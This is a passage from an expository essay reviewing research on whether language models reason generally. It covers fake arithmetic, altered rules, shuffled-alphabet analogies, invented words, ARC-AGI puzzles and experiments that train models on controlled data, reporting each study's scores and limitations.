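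## Tests with changed rules, invented words and new puzzles

A changed-rule test gives a familiar task a new rule, so that the remembered answer is wrong. In 2020, nostalgebraist proposed tests of this kind that use fake arithmetics. In the simplest example, every sum is one too high, so 2 + 2 = 5 and 10 + 7 = 18. (Researchers have since traced how some networks compute these sums.) If a model had a general ability to learn formal systems, nostalgebraist predicted, it would score far above chance on fake arithmetic and at most a bit lower than on real arithmetic. Its scores would also depend more on a system's complexity than on its likeness to real arithmetic.

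The third prediction is the hardest for a narrow skill to meet. For example, an operation that always gives the larger of two numbers is very simple but nothing like addition. A second operation is ordinary addition, except that the sum is one too high whenever both numbers end in the same digit. It is more complicated, but ordinary addition still gives the right answer nine times out of ten. A general learner should find the first operation easier, while a model that relies on its skill at ordinary addition should score better on the second.

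The reader who defended general reasoning wanted the prompt to announce the made-up operation, for example with "@", but the choice of symbol changes what the test measures. If the plus sign stays, the model has to overcome a habit as well as learn a rule, as with the flipped labels on film reviews, so it could fail from habit alone. A new symbol avoids this problem, as "foo" and "bar" do. Another commenter argued that many people would fail too. If so, a model's low score means little until someone gives people the same test.

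### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. One task was two-digit addition in unusual number bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 35 + 46, the right column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the last digit is 2 and 1 is carried. The left column is then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, where ordinary addition gives 81.

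The prompt stated the base, so the model had to apply a rule, not discover it. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent, on 1,000 problems in each base:

| Base | Immediate answer | With written steps | With written steps, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 (ordinary) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

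GPT-4 mostly understood the task. When asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Yet without examples it did far worse in base 9 than in base 10, and the order of the scores goes against nostalgebraist's third prediction. GPT-4 scored higher in bases that are more common in text. Base 9 is no more complicated than base 8, and base 16 needs six extra digits, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and rarely use 9 or 11.

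In the last column, GPT-4 scores 88% in base 9 and nearly 100% in base 10, which is close to what nostalgebraist meant by "a bit worse". Wu and colleagues draw a less favorable conclusion, emphasizing that 16 examples did not close the gap and that the later ones added little. The examples included worked solutions, so GPT-4 may have learned from them when to carry, which is easier than inferring an unknown rule.

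Addition was not the only task on which a change of rule hurt. With written steps and no examples, GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Task | Ordinary rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a program prints, when lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal, when knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET, when one of the matching rules is reversed | 100% | 61.0% |
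| Say whether a conclusion follows, when the premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Half the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing. Performance on logic fell much less. Models that did well under the ordinary rules also tended to do well under the altered ones, which suggests that some of their ability carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are not mutually exclusive, and that the models did some of both.

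The researchers did not test people. They expected people to adapt to the new rules given enough time, but acknowledged that an altered task can be harder in itself. For example, a musician who knows a melody in one key may recall it in that key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

### MatheMagic

The closest thing to the experiment nostalgebraist asked for came five years later. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, took calculations from a well-known collection of school word problems and altered them by nine rules. This is what each rule can do to 123 + 10, which is ordinarily 133:

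| Rule | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap operators (here + means ×) | 123 × 10 | 1230 |
| Swap two digits (here 1 and 2) | 213 + 20 = 233, then swap back | 133 |
| Reverse the digits | 321 + 1 = 322, then reverse | 223 |
| Rotate the digits | 312 + 1 = 313, then rotate | 331 |
| Add a constant (here 5) | 133 + 5 | 138 |
| Negate the result | −(133) | −133 |
| Keep only the remainder (here after dividing by 11) | 133 = 12 × 11 + 1 | 1 |
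| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value (here cos 60°) | 0.5 + 10 | 10.5 |
| Change the base of the result (here to 8) | 133 = 2 × 64 + 0 × 8 + 5 | 205 |

A computer picks the calculations and the details of each rule at random, so a model's developers cannot have trained it on the answers. The researchers generated five sets of 405 problems. In the prompt, they told the model that mathematical notation had changed and that it should use only the context provided. This largely meets the reader's demand for a warning, though the familiar symbols remained.

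Suppose the hidden rule is to add 5, and the prompt contains these examples:

> 15 + 4 = 24
> 6 * 3 = 23
> 20 - 8 = 17
> 12 + 9 = ?

The ordinary answers to the first three are 19, 18 and 12. Each printed answer is 5 higher, whatever the operation, so the last answer should be 26. A model that defaults to ordinary arithmetic will output 21. The first example alone doesn't settle the rule, because it also fits rules such as "add 9 to the first number", which the second example rules out.

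The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to infer the rule from examples. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The others are not, though the prompt asked every model to reason step by step.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
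| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |

A model could get a fifth of the answers right before it had any information about the rule, because in about 20% of the problems the changed rule gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. The digit swap in the list of rules is one example, since the answer is 133 either way. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model all scored exactly 19.8%, the score each would get by giving the ordinary answer every time.

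To see how much the models learned, we can remove this floor. If a model has a score of s and the ordinary answer is right for a fraction f of the problems, then its accuracy on the rest is at least

(s − f) / (1 − f).

With f = 0.198 and 512 examples, this gives at least 84% for GPT-5 and at least 39% for the largest Qwen model. With only 8 examples, GPT-5 reached 67%.

GPT-5 therefore satisfies nostalgebraist's first two predictions fairly well. It did a bit worse on fake arithmetic than on real arithmetic, but far better than it could have done by ignoring the examples. It also got most of its improvement from the first eight examples, as expected of a learner that needs only enough examples to identify the rule. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned nothing, although it could clearly do ordinary sums, since otherwise it would have scored well below the floor. Evidently a model can be able to calculate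 without being able to pick up new rules of calculation.

The third prediction is harder to check, because the paper breaks down its results by rule only for Qwen2.5 72B. That model did best when the rule was to add a constant or change the sign, and struggled when it was to change the base, which looks like an effect of complexity. It also kept giving ordinary answers when the rule was to swap or reverse digits, even after 512 examples, though these rules take only a few words to state. They require taking numbers apart, which may be difficult because of how models divide text into tokens.

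Success on this test is also limited evidence of general reasoning, because all nine rules combine operations that appear in school textbooks. A model that knows these operations only has to work out which one the prompt uses, and with which constant, digits or base. Choosing among a thousand such possibilities takes about 10 bits of information. The model does learn this from the prompt, and it learns much more than GPT-3 did with flipped labels, but a fully general reasoner should also be able to learn formal systems that are not built from familiar parts.

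### Stated rules and inferred rules

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that models are good at applying a rule they are told but struggle to infer one from examples. They base this on a second version of the test, in which the prompt describes the rule in words:

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule inferred from 512 examples | Rule stated, with 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
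| GPT-5-nano | 83.5% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5% | 38.7% | 72.2% |

The conclusion is right for most of these models. The largest Qwen model scored 30 points higher when it was told the rule than when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples.

The paper's conclusion does not hold for GPT-5, which did slightly better with examples alone than with the rule alone. The paper notes this exception when it compares the models but leaves it out of the conclusion. GPT-5 scored 96.4% when given both the examples and the description, so having to infer the rule lowered its score by about 9 points. Some of that drop may not reflect a failure to reason, because several rules can fit the same examples, as the researchers acknowledge. But GPT-5 needed 64 examples to do as well as it did with a one-sentence description.

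The experiment has no human scores, partly because the researchers saw no fair way to set a time limit for a person reading hundreds of sums. So nobody knows whether most people would score above or below 73% after eight examples.

### Can training teach the skill?

If learning new rules is a single general ability, practice on some rules should help with others. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B further on their altered problems, with 2,500 eight-example prompts for each rule.

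When the researchers trained the model on all nine rules, it improved greatly on the problems it had practiced, by up to 61 points. It improved much less on new problems with the same rules, and got 21 points worse on new digit-swapping problems. The researchers then left one rule at a time out of the training and tested the model on that rule. Its score rose by 31 points when the missing rule was to change the sign of the answer, rose by only 0.4 points when it was to keep a remainder, and fell by 25.5 points when it was to swap digits. Training on just one rule made the model worse at the others.

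This is what we would expect if the model had learned separate skills, but the training may not have been suited to teaching anything more general. All the training problems came from a single random seed, which also fixes details such as the constant, so the model may have trained on too few versions of each rule. The experiment also used one fairly small model, and we can infer little from it about GPT-5, which had learned to infer such rules in some other way.

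A comparison of two existing models points in the same direction. The standard Qwen2.5 7B scored 19.0% with no examples and 34.7% with 64. A version its developers had trained further on mathematics rose only from 19.6% to 20.4%. The extra training seems to have made the model less able to learn made-up mathematics.

The way a model is rewarded in training may matter as much as what it practices. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, used 472 competition-style math problems and stated a changed rule in each prompt. One such rule puts addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared training that rewards only a correct final answer with training that rewards each correct step:

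| Model | Reward for | Ordinary rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same results under ordinary rules, so an ordinary math test would not have revealed the difference. Models rewarded for final answers often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the usual order. Among the models rewarded this way, the rule change hurt the larger Qwen more than the smaller one. But all the models in the study had 8 billion weights or fewer, and GPT-5's results on MatheMagic suggest the finding may not hold for much larger ones.

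### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Altered rules have also been central to a long argument about analogy puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one. Such a puzzle resembles a one-shot prompt, since the solver has to find a rule in a single example and apply it to a new case.

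Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave these puzzles to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model did better than the students overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76, so if a student had an even chance of solving a puzzle, the model had about a 64% chance. The model and the students tended to do poorly on the same puzzles.

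In a second test, Webb and colleagues invented a text version of Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that psychologists use to measure reasoning about new problems. The solver has to complete a grid of digits such as this one:

> [2] [5] [6]
> [5] [6] [2]
> [6] [2] [ ]

Each row contains the same three digits in a different order, so the answer is 5. The model again beat the average student, although the best student answered every problem correctly. The researchers had designed these puzzles from scratch, so the model could not have seen them before. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained to do so.

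Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that the ordinary alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences. In *Response* (2023), they put the letters in a random order, beginning x, y, l, k, w, and stated the new order in the prompt. They argued that a general ability to reason by analogy should work equally well with any alphabet. GPT-3 did poorly with this one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, made seven alphabets of each kind, and wrote 420 puzzles for each degree of shuffling. They also used alphabets made of symbols. Across all the puzzles, including those in the ordinary alphabet, these were the scores:

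| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (134 recruited online) | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |

People did about equally well however much the alphabet changed. The models got worse when letters changed places, and worse still when symbols replaced them. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other sensible rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Changing *i j k l* to *i j k e*, for instance, makes sense if the last letter of the example became an *e*.

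People did worse on a harder version. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell added puzzles in which the new string also differs in form from the example, for instance by having every letter doubled. On puzzles with one such difference, people scored 35.8% and GPT-3 scored 33.3%, though GPT-3 was not given the puzzles with symbols. This supports the 2020 commenter's warning that many people would fail a test of unfamiliar rules. A standard for general reasoning is too high if it excludes most people as soon as the letters are doubled.

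Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices in two ways, with very different effects:

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random position | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 scored almost as well when symbols replaced the digits, so its success did not depend on familiar numbers. This is better evidence of abstract reasoning than the original result. But moving the blank lowered its score by 33 points, even though the rule stayed the same. A general ability to find the rule should not depend on where the blank is. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, so it had not misread the puzzle. A network trained to predict what comes next may be much better at completing a pattern at its end than at filling a gap in the middle.

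### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that the shuffled alphabets tested the wrong thing. These puzzles require knowing how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters at most two places apart in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

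They therefore gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run computer programs. Take one of their puzzles, in a shuffled alphabet that starts with x y l k w b f z t and has q a h v g m further on:

> [q a h v] [q a h m]
> [k w b f] [ ? ]

GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position. Counting from zero, *v* is at position 15 and *m* at position 17, so the last letter moves forward by two. The letter *f* is at position 6, so it becomes the letter at position 8, *t*, and the answer is *k w b t*. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use a program or that positions mattered.

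GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles when it couldn't run programs, and 22.5% when it could but was told not to. When it ran programs, it did about as well as people. According to a 2024 preprint of the reply, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two. Nine of the failures were on one kind of puzzle, where GPT-4 guessed how far the letters moved without running a program to check. It solved only one puzzle of that kind, after checking the distance.

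Lewis and Mitchell had already asked GPT-4 which letter comes after a given one in each altered alphabet, and it was almost always right. That makes it harder to blame counting for failures on puzzles that need only the next letter. But the low score on distances suggests that GPT-4 had trouble noticing that *e* is one place after *d*, which is a different task from finding the letter after *d*.

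The reply shows that GPT-4 could find and state the rule behind many of these puzzles once it had a reliable way to measure distances. Without a program to measure them, it could fail a puzzle even if it was able to find the rule, so a low score is not a good reason to conclude that a model cannot reason. The result gives less support to the claim about GPT-3, which had no such tool. A critic can also say that GPT-4 succeeded by turning an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description, but point out that people also solve new problems by turning them into ones they know.

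By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about what counts as reasoning by analogy than about what the models did. Webb and colleagues want to separate analogy from auxiliary skills such as counting, as a psychologist does when testing a small child. Lewis and Mitchell want to know whether a model still succeeds when the task changes. GPT-4 might well have been able to reason by analogy by Webb and colleagues' standard, but not robustly enough to meet Lewis and Mitchell's. Neither side tested reasoning models, which can check their own counting at length.

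### Invented words

GPT-3's sentences with invented words were not a real wug test, but Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues gave ChatGPT one in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023). They used new sets of invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish that could not have been in its training text. ChatGPT did much worse than systems built specifically for the task, especially in English, the language it had seen most.

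This weakness is surprising in a model that writes fluent English, and it shows that we can infer little from fluency about a model's grasp of a particular rule. But it is poor evidence against general reasoning, because an invented word breaks into unfamiliar tokens and the best past tense of a made-up verb is partly a matter of taste. For example, "spling" could become "splinged", "splang" or "splung".

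A model that gives the right form could be following a rule or comparing the new word with similar words it has stored. For regular forms both methods give the same answer, so a standard wug test cannot distinguish them. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* by studying how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity*, as in "availability", and adjectives in *-ish* nearly always take *-ness*. Others, such as those in *-ous*, vary, as in "curiosity" and "nervousness".

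The researchers used GPT-J, whose training text is public. They fitted two simple models of word formation to the words in that text. One learned rules, and the other compared each new word with stored examples. They then tested which model better predicted GPT-J's choices for invented adjectives. The two did equally well on regular endings, but on variable endings the model that used stored examples matched GPT-J's choices much more closely. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often particular words occurred in its training text, even for regular endings, and a rule that ignores individual words would not produce this.

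Berko inferred knowledge of a rule from success with new words, and the finding makes that inference harder to extend to language models. GPT-J handled words it had never seen, but apparently did so based on their similarity to words it had seen. Success with new words therefore shows that the model did not memorize the answer, but it does not show that the model has learned a rule, let alone that it can reason in general. People may form many words in the same way, and nobody thinks this prevents them from reasoning.

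### New puzzles

These tests all change something familiar, such as sums, the alphabet or English suffixes. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, instead starts from unfamiliar rules. He published it in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence.

Each puzzle is in effect a few-shot prompt made of pictures. The solver gets usually about three pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. In one puzzle, the rule is to color yellow any area enclosed by green squares. The rules draw on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the puzzles need no English. Since the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, a procedure for solving one is little help with the others.

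This is close to what nostalgebraist meant by general reasoning, and GPT-3 scored 0% on it. That result is less decisive than it looks. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, or 900 squares. If each square takes one token, a single example with two full-size grids takes 1,800 of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once, which leaves too little room for a new grid of the same size. Many of the puzzles are much smaller, so lack of space can't explain all the failures, but GPT-3 also had to read each picture as a line of text and answer without any working.

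Progress was slow for four years, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. A study at New York University found that people recruited online averaged about 64% on a public set of the puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public training puzzles, which had the same format as the test puzzles but different rules.

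The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. People averaged about 60%, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The version of o3 then available scored about 3%, which suggested that its success on the first version had not come from a very general ability. But in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, at about $14 per puzzle.

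These scores are much better evidence of general reasoning than GPT-3's sums and analogies were, because each puzzle requires the solver to find a rule that the training text is unlikely to contain in the same form. They are still not conclusive, because a company can generate millions of similar puzzles for its model to practice on, which is the problem Chollet warned about with unlimited training data. A high score can also depend heavily on the kind of puzzle, as shown by o3's fall from 87.5% to 3% between versions of the test, though the two scores came from different releases of o3.

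The foundation's next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. There are no solved examples, so it no longer tests few-shot learning. A model could do well on the earlier puzzles without being able to explore in this way.

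## Experiments that control or trace the training data

A puzzle is new to a model only if the training text contained nothing like it, and nobody can be sure of that when the model has trained on much of the web. Brown and colleagues could search GPT-3's training text for particular sums, but not for everything that might teach a model to add. A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch only on data chosen in advance, then test it on something else. The models in these experiments are all smaller than GPT-3, most of them far smaller, which limits what we can conclude about GPT-3 from the results.

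### From a list of tasks to a general method

The tightest control comes from artificial tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on nothing but linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example pairs an input x, which is another list of eight numbers, with an output

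y = w · x + noise,

where w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The model reads up to 16 examples with the same w and has to predict each output from the examples before it. The experimenters chose how many different w's occurred in training.

In a version with two hidden numbers and no noise, suppose training included only the tasks (2, −1) and (0, 3), and the prompt comes from a new task, (1, 2). The input (3, 1) gives 5, and (1, 4) gives 9. For the same inputs, the first training task would give 5 and −2, and the second would give 3 and 12. The second fits better, so a model that can only choose between the training tasks will use (0, 3) and predict 3 for the input (4, 1). A model that can solve for w will find (1, 2) and correctly predict 6.

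Both approaches have exact formulas. The best predictor for the training tasks averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian account of task recognition, with a finite list of known tasks. If w can instead be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

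ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula makes no reference to a list of tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula, doing very well on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training the model for longer on the same tasks. Somewhat below the threshold, the extra training moved the model back toward the first formula. Above it, the extra training improved the model's performance on new tasks.

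Training rewarded the model only for its performance on the listed tasks, and the first formula is by definition the best at those. A model above the threshold therefore learned the general method even though the first formula would have scored slightly better in training. This is a small-scale case of Branwen's suggestion about GPT-3, that enough variety in training favors a general procedure over many stored ones. It also answers part of the parsimony debate by showing that training can reach the general solution more readily than the particular one.

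The threshold depended on the network and the tasks. It was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, perhaps because a small network has less room to store a list of tasks. When w had 8, 16 and 32 hidden numbers, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks, so it doubled with the length of w, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of web text, so we can't say whether GPT-3 was trained on enough tasks to pass such a threshold.

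### How new can a new task be?

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same bell curve as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the space of possible tasks out of training. They treated each task as an arrow of fixed length in ten dimensions and trained each model only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, with 180 degrees covering every direction.

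Models trained on angles up to about 120 degrees did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Models trained on a wider range did equally well everywhere, even on arrows pointing almost the opposite way from the center of the region. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees. The Bayesian formula can't explain the success outside the region, because a predictor that gives zero probability to tasks there can never infer one of them.

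The models generalized less far than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given direction, and more than 99% lie within 135 degrees. The models had therefore trained on most of the space before they mastered the rest, though the most distant new tasks were still 60 degrees from anything in training. Models trained on regions as small as 45 degrees also had some success outside them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports the general finding with a mathematical analysis in which varied training lets a model solve tasks that had zero probability in training.

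Variety doesn't always help, however. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the error when training and test tasks vary in different ways. Suppose that the first of two hidden numbers has a variance of 1.8 in training and the second only 0.2. A simple measure of mismatch divides each number's variance in the test by its variance in training and takes the average. If the test tasks vary as the training tasks did, the mismatch is 1. If the variances are the other way round, it is

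(0.2/1.8 + 1.8/0.2) / 2 ≈ 4.6.

The paper's own measure also accounts for the limited number of tasks and examples. In a small transformer, its rank correlation with the model's error across sets of test tasks was 0.99. When the match was poor, adding training tasks could increase the error.

The task in these studies is always a weighted sum, even when the numbers in w are unfamiliar. A model that can infer any w has learned one skill, linear regression, just as a child who can add any two numbers has learned addition. The studies show how a model can generalize from a list of tasks to a whole family of tasks, but not how it could generalize from one family to another. There is some evidence that such models can't. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, cite an earlier experiment in which a transformer trained on linear functions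 and cosines failed when a task combined the two.

### In-context learning from DNA

Those transformers trained only on data that looked like few-shot prompts, whereas GPT-3 acquired in-context learning as a by-product of training on ordinary text. Breslow and colleagues investigated whether this by-product depends on something special about human language. They tested Evo2, a family of models with up to 40 billion weights trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences.

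The experiment used 100 rules for changing one string of eight bits into another. One rule was "flip every bit, then set the first four to zero", which turns 01011100 into 00000011. In each prompt, randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, the example becomes ACACCCAA followed by AAAAAACC. For comparison, the Qwen3 language models were given the same problems with randomly chosen digits in place of the letters.

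With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of new strings right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion weights, got about 35%. Accuracy generally rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples doubled. Both kinds of model did better than a program that always guessed the most common output in the prompt, so they were using the input and not just the outputs they had been shown. Both were nearly perfect on rules that always give the same output, but Evo2 got only about 20% right when the output depended on all eight bits.

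The comparison between the two model families means little. The largest Qwen3 model copied a string unchanged in only 12.5% of trials, though Qwen3 models copy strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts may have favored Evo2. The more important result is that a DNA model could do this at all.

Evo2 was trained only on DNA, so nobody would credit it with general reasoning in the broad sense. A very limited model can therefore have some ability to pick up new rules from a prompt, which further weakens the argument that GPT-3's gains show general reasoning. The result also counts against nostalgebraist's doubt that a language model would develop a generic capacity for abstract patterns, since Evo2 developed a modest one just by predicting DNA.

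### A model with an elementary school education

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of control to ordinary English in *LittleLearner*. They started from a large collection of educational web pages and tried to keep only what an American child would encounter by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. They first removed pages with too many words that people learn after age 12, then pages that a trained classifier labeled too advanced, then pages with algebraic notation such as 2x + 3 = 7, and finally pages with terms typical of higher grades. This left 88 billion tokens.

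The researchers deliberately made the filter strict. On a test set of graded school texts, it rejected all the advanced passages and about 65% of the elementary ones. On another set, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 advanced passages, but only three of the passages it let through contained ideas that were clearly too advanced.

LittleLearner is a model with 5 billion weights trained on the filtered pages. A control model of the same size and design was trained on unfiltered pages. When asked, LittleLearner describes gravity as the force that pulls everything down and Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces.

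The main test was a set of math problems sorted by school grade. LittleLearner did about as well as the control on elementary problems and fell further behind with each grade above that. Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, it solved fewer than half as many as the control. The researchers then tried to extend its abilities in several ways:

| Change | Up to fifth grade | Above fifth grade |
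|---|---|---|
| Larger model (0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights) | Large gain | Some gain in grades 6 and 7, almost none in grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Clear gain | Small gain |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | Modest gain | No gain |
| Written explanations in the prompt | No gain | No gain |

Including harder problems in the reinforcement learning, rather than only elementary ones, made no difference. The control gained much more on advanced problems from the same procedure, so the gap between the two models widened. The worked examples made LittleLearner's answers to advanced problems more like the examples, for instance shorter, but not more accurate.

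The results for worked examples are what task recognition predicts. The other results are some evidence that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but this study's training was brief compared with the reinforcement learning that leading companies use.

LittleLearner's size is the main reason for caution. It has about a thirty-fifth as many weights as GPT-3 and was trained with roughly a hundredth as much computation. In 2020 even OpenAI's 13-billion-weight model was poor at few-shot arithmetic, so we would hardly expect a smaller one to learn new mathematics from a prompt. Li and colleagues also say that in-context learning may be weaker at this scale. The control model shows that a network of this size can learn eighth-grade skills in pretraining, but not that it could learn them from three examples.

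The test was also harsh. The filter had removed algebraic notation, so the problems often required LittleLearner to use unfamiliar symbols and an unfamiliar method at once. Children take three years to get from fifth grade to eighth, and many who reason well would fail the same test after three worked examples. A fairer test of general reasoning would teach the model one small new idea at a time, using notation from its training data.

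### Programming for a model from 1930

Training data can also be limited by date instead of by school grade. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They wanted to find out whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program from examples (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Researchers put randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt and asked for a new one, giving each model 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily as they got larger, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

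In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since the line contains other signs that had to stay the same. But with 100 attempts at each problem, a model that copies the example with occasional random changes could also make the right change by chance.

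Ciphers were common long before 1931, so decoding was not new to talkie. It learned enough of the unfamiliar notation from the prompt to make a correct change. LittleLearner did not manage as much with eighth-grade math, though talkie's result is still far short of learning to program.

The control was imperfect because some later text got into the training data, so talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. The old text was also full of scanning errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of talkie's disadvantage may therefore come from bad scans rather than its lack of knowledge about computers.

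Levine and colleagues also want to test whether such models can arrive by themselves at inventions and discoveries made after the cutoff. Their examples include the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

### Can a model discover zero?

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether models could make a much smaller discovery, the use of zero as a number. They trained models on 10,000 problems that add and subtract single digits, such as 4+9−8+8=13, but left out every problem in which zero appears as a number. The symbol 0 occurred only as the last digit of an answer, as in 5+5=10. The test problems included 3−3 and 2+6+0.

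None of the models could do them, whether they were tiny transformers or the size of the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. They failed with or without earlier training on English text. Two open models with about a billion weights also failed when the researchers replaced the digits with new symbols, so that the models couldn't use what they had already learned about zero.

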